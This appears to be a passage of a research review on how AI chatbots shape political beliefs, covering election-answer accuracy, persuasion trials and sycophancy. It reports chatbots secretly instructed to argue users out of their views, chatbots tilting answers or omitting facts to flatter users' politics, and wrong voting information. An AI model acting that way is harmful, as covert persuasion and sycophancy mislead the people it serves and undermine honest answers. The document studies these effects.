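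Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024, collecting more than 16 million answers. They found that cues in a prompt could shift the answers. Hsu's article, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes work on the 2026 elections by a team that includes the political scientist Adam Berinsky. Berinsky advises voters not to treat AI as a neutral source, though the team says it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

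Wording also affects which sources a chatbot uses. Gardner's organization, Innovating for the Public Good, collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI services (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). When a question repeated an attack on a Democratic candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%. Two voters who ask about the same candidate may therefore get answers drawn from different sources because one of them has heard the attack and mentions it.

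Answers also vary with the language of the question. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of English answers about voting were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The three chatbots Piper tested expressed the same values in every language, so a model can have consistent values and still give Spanish speakers worse factual answers.

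### Agreement and accuracy

Two chatbots can agree and both be wrong, so agreement rates need checking against the truth. Voting rules are useful for this because officials publish the correct answers and a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote.

In Gardner's October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter needed.

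The table sets these tests beside Forum AI's scores for accuracy on news questions, as Statement reports them.

| Chatbot | Accurate and complete answers on voting rules (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Wrong or outdated answers on voting (Gardner) | Accuracy on news questions (Statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89% | one in ten | 91.1% |
| Gemini | 84% | not given | 75.4% |
| Grok | 66% | not tested | 57.1% |
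| Claude | 64% | one in three | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | not tested | not tested |
| Meta AI | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Copilot | not tested | one in four | not tested |

The tests agree fairly well about which chatbots did best, with ChatGPT first each time, but the exact figures are less dependable. de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and they chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. For every chatbot except Meta's, they used the interface for software developers, which may lack the election safeguards in the ordinary apps. They also tested free versions, which are weaker than the companies' best models but which most voters use.

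Differences between chatbots matter because people choose one for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy on voting. A Claude user in Gardner's sample was about three times as likely as a ChatGPT user to get a wrong or outdated answer. If the chatbots make different mistakes, two neighbours could go to vote with conflicting information even if neither is partisan.

Chatbots have also struggled with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok was inconsistent and had trouble recognizing AI-generated images and video. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, people who used chatbots to check claims encountered more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). Little reliable reporting exists at such moments, so models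 lack the large body of text that usually makes their answers similar.

### When every chatbot makes the same mistake

People can catch scattered errors by asking a second chatbot, but only to the extent that the chatbots' mistakes are independent.

Suppose two chatbots each get 14% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, an answer they agree on has only a 2.6% chance of being wrong. If half of each chatbot's mistakes are shared with the other, the chance is about 8%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is still 14%, so the second answer adds nothing. When chatbots share mistakes, asking a second one can resemble Wittgenstein's example of buying another copy of the same newspaper to check the first, even if different companies made the chatbots.

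Different chatbots can make the same mistake. In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs on X during protests in Los Angeles. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* found that nearly 68% of the 434 replies that tagged Grok were mainly attempts to verify the images. The photographs were real, but Grok and ChatGPT made the same error about them. Anyone who doubted Grok and checked with ChatGPT would have become more confident in a false answer.

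An error can reach several chatbots through the websites they read. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how 13 models respond to sources of different quality. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular news site gave some figure, which was either correct or off by a factor of two or three in either direction, asked again, and measured how much its answer had changed.

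Over nearly 670,000 trials with 132 news sites, the models were almost as likely to shift their answers further for an unreliable site as for a reliable one. A site's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. An error on a popular site could therefore appear in several chatbots' answers at once. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a figure was closer to the truth, but no better at judging the source. Simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate a site's reliability before answering.

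Researchers could use existing data to measure how often chatbots fail on the same questions. Of the 150 English questions about voting that de la Fuente and colleagues put to each chatbot, ChatGPT fell short on about 16 and Claude on about 54. If their failures were unrelated, both would have fallen short on about six questions. A much larger overlap would mean that some questions are hard for chatbots in general, and the researchers could then check whether the two had given the same wrong answer.

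Experts can also be wrong, and a chatbot that follows them will repeat their mistakes. Hvylya reports that Williams accepts this, and also the risk that the range of views in circulation will shrink. Matthews makes a similar point about television. In 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged segregation on buses in the South. The networks gave Americans a shared picture that left out views many people later accepted.

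A society can recover from a shared mistake if enough people check facts in other ways, but some people on X seem to be doing less of this. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how active these volunteers would have been without Grok, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In the three months after Grok launched on X, requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below that estimate. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about displayed a note, and that Grok gave about thirty answers for each post that did. AI systems have also begun to write notes, and they wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January, up from 11% in December 2025.

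## How far beliefs move when people consult a chatbot

How far a chatbot moves people depends largely on whether they argue with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), one chatbot argued openly with Americans about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A single conversation moved support by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot took. Another chatbot made the same case during everyday conversations when an opportunity arose, and moved support by 1 point over eight weeks, which could be chance. No single weight of advice, such as the 20% in Burn-Murdoch's simulation, can fit both results.

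For shared beliefs, the size of these shifts matters less than whether some groups move further than others.

### Looking up political facts

People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want information rather than an argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested how this affects their knowledge. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British adults eligible to vote, in the four days after the July 2024 general election. About four in ten used chatbots, and 32% of those users had asked one about politics or current affairs in the past four weeks, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. In answer to another question in the same survey, 9% named chatbots as a source of political information. Of those who had asked chatbots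 about politics or current affairs, 87% found them accurate and 62% thought them politically neutral.

The researchers then ran randomized trials with new participants. In the first, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, half true and half false. They spent nearly 20 minutes researching two of the four topics, picked at random, and rated the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much people's answers change without any research.

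Chatbot users and search users both ended up slightly better informed. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. The differences between the two groups' changes could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search engines are equally good, which slightly overstates the evidence. They defined in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and the margin of error on their estimate is about twice as wide. Search engines could have been better by as much as a third of the average benefit, or chatbots by as much as half. The trial does rule out a large loss of knowledge from using chatbots, which was the main fear.

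American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

All these topics had been in the news for years, so the trials didn't test the local and recent questions that chatbots get wrong more often. The British trial also used older models. Repeating its comparison of chatbots with web search today would partly compare two AI systems, because search results now include AI-written summaries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that chatbots' behaviour changes with each release.

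Doing research also moved people's political opinions a little towards the progressive side, by the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A left-leaning chatbot therefore can't be the whole reason.

In a second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o. Some got a version instructed to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed, and these versions had no more effect than the ordinary one. But the trial could have missed real shifts in belief. The persuasive version argued for a side picked at random, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the averages. The agreeable version could have hardened opinions on both sides without moving the average. The measure of extremism counted people who switched sides on an issue, so it would miss anyone who became more extreme on the same side.

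Average gains can also hide differences between groups. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, conclude that searching with a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. The British trials' main results are averages, so they don't show whether less educated people gained as much as graduates.

### Conspiracy theories

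Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in 2024 in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot given those reasons then argued against the theory. Confidence fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was about as large two months later. This seemed to contradict Nguyen's account of echo chambers, which implies that contrary evidence should do little to persuade people who have learned to distrust its source.

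Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, put the effects in the two original experiments at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for a correction. To find the cause, they ran two new experiments with 2,193 believers, removing one feature at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

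So most of the effect came from the evidence, and a human with the same evidence might do about as well. That counts against the idea that conspiracy believers can't be reasoned with. It is weaker evidence against Nguyen, because before the conversation the believers trusted generative AI about as much as other people did. Nobody had discredited the chatbot to them the way Martin's friend had discredited it to him. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which bias warnings cut persuasion by 28%, comes closer to testing that situation.

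Early estimates of how much chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs now look like the high end of the range. Velez and colleagues cite a running review that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, about half what the original experiments found.

How far beliefs move seems to depend on the subject. In 2024, people most often chose to discuss a theory about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which affects few people's lives today. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) instead studied beliefs in theories about COVID-19. After people debated a chatbot they knew was AI, their confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points out of 100, and 12% of believers became sceptics. In the control group, confidence rose by about 1 point and almost nobody became a sceptic.

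The same chatbot was nearly twice as effective when the researchers told people that they were talking to a human, such as a journalist. People also thought this supposed human was more neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found no meaningful difference between the two labels in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have since become warier of chatbots, especially about health. Part of the difference may also come from the analysis, which left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were suspicious in general, leaving them out would make the human label look more effective than it was.

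### Group statements

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator designed to find common ground rather than argue for a position. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a divisive question, such as immigration, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse. The members criticized the draft and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

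A mediator can help only people who join the discussion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) cite their earlier finding that people are less willing to join a deliberation led by AI than an identical one led by a human, and that they expect the AI-led one to be of lower quality.

Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on their democratic respect for opponents. Two groups could therefore move closer on immigration and still distrust each other as much as before.

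### Chatbots told to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders of increasing skill. British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

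| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's material that was false had almost no relation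 to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance.

Behaviour showed the same pattern. In another of the experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

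Chatbots can also shift support for political candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is large for political persuasion but small next to Hackenburg's 13 points, probably because most people know more about presidential candidates than about any single policy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so if partisans did choose different chatbots, one side's chatbot might also be better at changing minds.

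### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot's owner could also quietly slant its answers. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to test how well this would work. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each participant's view of basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The researchers chose basic income because few people hold fixed opinions about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work or money.

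Basic income still rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across it, even though the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and by the end 60% of the group had come across basic income. Across the eight weeks, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

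The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a finer three-question scale, the covert chatbot moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, just enough to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36.

Rarity explains only part of this. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert chatbot moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as far as the open conversation did. Participants who got more of the covert arguments didn't move further than those who got fewer. The covert arguments were also short, at around 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, as Hackenburg's results suggest, arguments this short can't move them much.

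A slanted chatbot changed beliefs more when the user raised the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to ask the chatbot about social media. It gave some of them, chosen at random, a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The first group ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is closer to how a slanted chatbot would work in practice, since it only has to slant answers that users have asked for.

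People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more influence per conversation but would probably lose more users.

### Which groups move

Most of these studies report averages, and the comparisons between groups are patchy.

| Study | Groups compared | Result |
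|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Levels of education, and of trust in generative AI | No significant difference for either |
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | People who had trusted the service beforehand and people who hadn't | 0.060 and 0.021 standard deviations, a difference that could be chance |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | Supporters and opponents of basic income | 0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations |
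| PsyPost | Strong partisans | They moved too |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 49 groups by demographics, politics and psychology | AI clearly beat human persuaders in 45 |

The evidence on party is fairly reassuring. Strong partisans shifted their views in the election trials, where the chatbots were especially good at softening opposition to a candidate, for example by persuading Trump supporters to think better of Kamala Harris. Strength of partisanship also made no reliable difference in the experiment with bias warnings.

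There is much less evidence about education and trust. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, so a study that easily finds an average effect can miss a gap between groups. In the covert experiment, people who trusted the service moved nearly three times as far as people who didn't, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations. That range includes both no difference and a difference much larger than the average effect.

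Hackenburg's result for 45 of 49 groups compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't measure how far each group moved. AI could beat humans by a similar margin in two groups that moved by very different amounts. AI's lead was larger among people who disagreed with the position at the start (8.7 points) than among people who largely agreed (3.7 points), though those who already agreed had less room to move. Because nobody told participants which partners were AI, the experiment can't show whether people who distrust AI would have resisted it.

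The direction of movement may be more consistent than its size. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots told to weaken people's political views made people less confident in those views for up to 21 days, but chatbots told to strengthen them had no detectable effect. If that holds elsewhere, arguing with a chatbot is more likely to leave people unsure than to make them more certain.

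### People who would not have asked

These experiments put people into conversations that many would never have started. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment that assigns everyone to a chatbot ensures that they receive the message, so it measures whether they accept it.

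Trust can affect both whether people consult a chatbot and how far its answers move them. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who asks about the flu vaccine 10 points towards having it, whether or not they trust it. If half of trusting people ask but only a tenth of distrustful people do, trusting people move 5 points on average and distrustful people move 1. An experiment that assigned both groups to use the chatbot would show equal effects because everyone would consult it. So equal effects across groups in experiments, even if confirmed, wouldn't guarantee equal effects in a country.

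Few people consult chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and about 0.01% involved a request for a voting recommendation. If the roughly 3% of adults in Pew's survey who had asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate had all moved 21 points in the same direction, the national result would have shifted by about 0.6 points. Real chatbots don't usually try to persuade, so the actual shift is probably far smaller.

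Several writers therefore expect modest effects. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce what they already do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but thinks this may be harder to turn into influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign can now use the technology. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an effect of about a percentage point would be very hard to detect in an election result.

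People may also dislike being approached by a campaign chatbot, especially one that openly tries to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about campaign outreach on issues they cared about. Respondents found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a human, and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also rated openly persuasive outreach worse than informative outreach.

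The case for small effects is strongest for politics, where somebody else usually wants the conversation to happen. It is weaker for health, law and money, because people bring those questions to chatbots themselves, as Ruth and Martin did with the vaccine. A chatbot that answers a question people care about but have no firm opinion on may move them much further than one that mentions basic income in passing. None of the persuasion experiments tested this.

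Researchers could test how trust affects beliefs by letting participants choose whether to use a chatbot. They could give a random half of a large sample free access to one, with a weekly reminder that it can answer health questions, and then compare the two halves' beliefs about vaccines at each level of prior trust. If access changed trusting people's beliefs more than other people's, but assigned conversations did not, trust would affect beliefs mainly by making people more likely to use the chatbot.

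## How chatbots tilt answers towards what users believe

Ruth and Martin got identical answers about the flu vaccine because they asked the same question and the chatbot had no other information about them. In everyday use, Martin might ask whether he is right that the vaccine mainly makes money for drug companies. The chatbot might also have saved his earlier complaints about health officials. Its answer to him could give more space to his doubts than its answer to Ruth. The neighbours could therefore trust the same chatbot equally and still end up with different beliefs.

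A chatbot can appropriately fit an answer to the user, for example by explaining a vaccine differently to a nurse and to a teenager while keeping the facts the same. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measures sycophancy by asking a model each question twice, adding a wrong belief such as "I think the answer is X" the second time, and counting the extra errors. Questions of political opinion have no agreed correct answers, so researchers usually compare the answers that people with different views receive.

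### Sycophancy learned in training

During post-training, companies often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model on many of these choices to predict what people prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this trains the chatbot to agree with users.

People prefer more agreeable answers, but only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one, paid workers picked the more helpful of two answers. They preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers, and 1.5 points in a collection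 from five countries.

Much of this preference was harmless, because people often favoured agreement when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly preferred the less agreeable one. How much a chatbot learns to flatter may therefore depend on whose ratings a company collects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these ratings, so they don't know how much sycophancy a small preference would produce.

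Companies also use AI models to score answers against written instructions, and those instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite values.

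Three points is a modest difference, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. But the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the researchers stopped training. Companies can also make their models too sycophantic, which is why OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Memory, identity and leading questions

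A chatbot can lean towards a user's views only if it has some clue to them. *Technological folie à deux* lists four sources of clues: the user's message, the conversation so far, the company's instructions and, in some chatbots, saved memories. If Martin mentions in March that he distrusts the health department, the software may save a note of this and, without showing him, insert it before a question he asks in October. The model then writes a reply suited to someone who distrusts the health department.

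To test whether chatbots tilt answers towards users' beliefs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before messages designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had almost no effect, so the models were responding to how well the user matched the message. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

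The users were invented and the messages were provocative, so these figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often ordinary users get such answers. Without any user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. This is worrying because chatbots may be least likely to correct the people who most resist correction.

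Describing a user's politics to a chatbot can be enough to change its answer. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 short news events, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models to comment on them. In some runs they also described the user to the model as one of Pew's nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

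All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's political label, by up to 9 points to the right or 7 to the left. When a user expressed an opinion without a label, most models moved towards that opinion, but Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, two models still shifted almost 7 points to the right, so the label affected their answers more than the stated opinion did.

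The models also left out more when they had information about the user. According to the judges, 9% of comments omitted one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it had a label for the user and 28% when the user had expressed an opinion. Users can't easily notice a missing fact, so an omission is harder to challenge than a claim they dislike.

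Fu and colleagues told the models that they were writing for a particular user, which encourages them to tailor their answers, so answers may shift less in everyday use. They also tested only single replies, and suspect that answers would shift more in a long conversation.

People can reveal their politics by how they word a question, even if they never state them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates contested terms, such as "death tax" for "estate tax", from slanted premises, such as the one in "Why did the governor let crime get out of control?" In Gardner's election tests, chatbots drew on different sources when a question repeated an attack on a candidate.

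### How far current models adjust political answers

The strongest evidence that chatbots adjust to users' views in full conversations comes from *AI Pandering* (2026). The study used AI models to play users with various political views, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They adjusted most to users with extreme views.

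Six leading chatbots almost never affirmed false claims about elections, but a chatbot can still tilt its answers towards what a user believes. It can reject a false claim in one reply and then, over several turns, sound less sure of the correction when the user seems to doubt it.

Users ask for some of this adjustment. During Japan's 2026 Lower House election, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. Changing a voter's policy positions shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details shifted them by 0.5 to 7. A voter who lists positions and asks for a matching party wants those positions to affect the answer. The small effect of demographics is reassuring, although age and sex are much weaker indicators of a person's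 politics than the labels that Fu and colleagues used.

Sycophancy also complicates measurements of chatbots' own politics. Researchers usually use fixed questionnaires, which tend to place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that these results partly reflect models adapting their answers to the kind of person who seems to be giving the test. If so, a conservative user might get less left-leaning answers than a researcher does.

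Leading models haven't become more sycophantic lately, at least in response to a single message. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice, each mentioning which way the user was leaning, to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024. The requests included no saved memories, so the results would not show any increase due to personalization.

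### Egorov and Sonin's model

Tilting an answer changes both what it says and how much people can learn from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyse both effects in a mathematical model of an AI that advises one person. The AI knows more than the person about some fact that matters to them, such as what a policy does. It aims both to be accurate and to raise the person's perceived welfare, which depends on how good things look to them. The second aim gives the AI a reason to tilt its message towards what the person would like to believe.

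In the model, sophisticated users expect this tilt and correct for it, while naive users underestimate it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the tilt affects each group.

Suppose a city has raised its minimum wage, and Nina and Carl ask the same chatbot how many of every 1,000 low-paid jobs disappeared as a result. Nina leans left, supports the policy and would like the answer to be 0. Carl leans right, opposes it and would feel vindicated by 40. Both expect about 20, give or take 10. The chatbot knows that the true figure is 30, and it gives equal weight to the truth and to the user's wishes:

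answer = 0.5 × truth + 0.5 × what the user would like to hear

Nina's answer is therefore 15 and Carl's is 35. Chatbots often hedge and people skim, so suppose the number a user takes away is typically off by 5.

If Nina and Carl are naive, they think the chatbot just reports the facts, with a typical error of about 5. Their own guesses have a typical error of about 10, so the chatbot seems four times as precise (precision is one divided by the square of the typical error). They should therefore move four-fifths of the way to its answer, by the formula given earlier for the best weight of advice. Nina ends at 16 and Carl at 32. They began with the same belief and are now 16 jobs apart. Nina is also further from the truth than before she asked, because the chatbot lowered its answer to suit her politics and she took the lower number as evidence about jobs.

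If they are sophisticated, they can undo the tilt by subtracting the half that comes from their wishes and doubling what remains. This gives both of them 30 on average, but it also doubles the answer's error, from 5 to 10. The corrected answer is no more precise than their own guesses, so they move only halfway towards it, to 25.

| Jobs lost per 1,000 (true figure: 30) | Nina | Carl |
|---|---|---|
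| Belief before asking | 20 | 20 |
| Belief after an untilted answer of 30 | 28 | 28 |
| The tilted answer | 15 | 35 |
| Belief afterwards, sophisticated user | 25 | 25 |
| Belief afterwards, naive user | 16 | 32 |

Sophisticated users still agree with each other, but they learn less than they would from an untilted answer. Egorov and Sonin attribute this loss to tilted answers changing less when the facts change. In the example, if the true figure were 10 instead of 30, an untilted answer would change by 20 but the tilted one by only 10, and vague wording hides a smaller change more easily.

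They also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, so those who know least about a subject may get the worst answers on it. Greater sophistication helps people interpret a message but can make the message worse, perhaps because an AI has to tilt its answers further to please someone who discounts the tilt.

The third, more surprising result is that the tilt does the most damage when a person's political preferences conflict with their prior beliefs. The usual worry about echo chambers is the opposite, that people hear what they already think. A supporter of the minimum wage who already expects no job losses has little to gain from a pleasing answer. But a supporter who fears that it costs many jobs would welcome being told otherwise, so a tilted answer could talk them out of a correct belief.

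A tilted answer can also shape the user's next question. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes a model in which a user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. Even though this user updates perfectly rationally on new evidence, they can gradually become certain of something false.

### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

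Chatbots that researchers have instructed to agree can harden political views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih's (2026) *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions* describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version had instructions to validate their views, another to question them, and a third had no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

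The sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. This makes the omissions that Fu and colleagues counted more worrying than compliments, since leaving out one side's facts is what changed attitudes here.

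*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how true information can mislead. Participants tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. A sycophantic AI gave them only examples that fitted their own guess, so they never saw a sequence that fitted the true rule but broke their guess. People who used an ordinary GPT model became about 5 points more confident over three rounds. People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule had to confront their mistakes and did better.

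Outside politics, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In the paper's experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

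Other trials found much less harm. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. People indicated which way they were leaning. Then they decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to a sycophantic one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of its arguments, and the sycophantic one did so in 77%.

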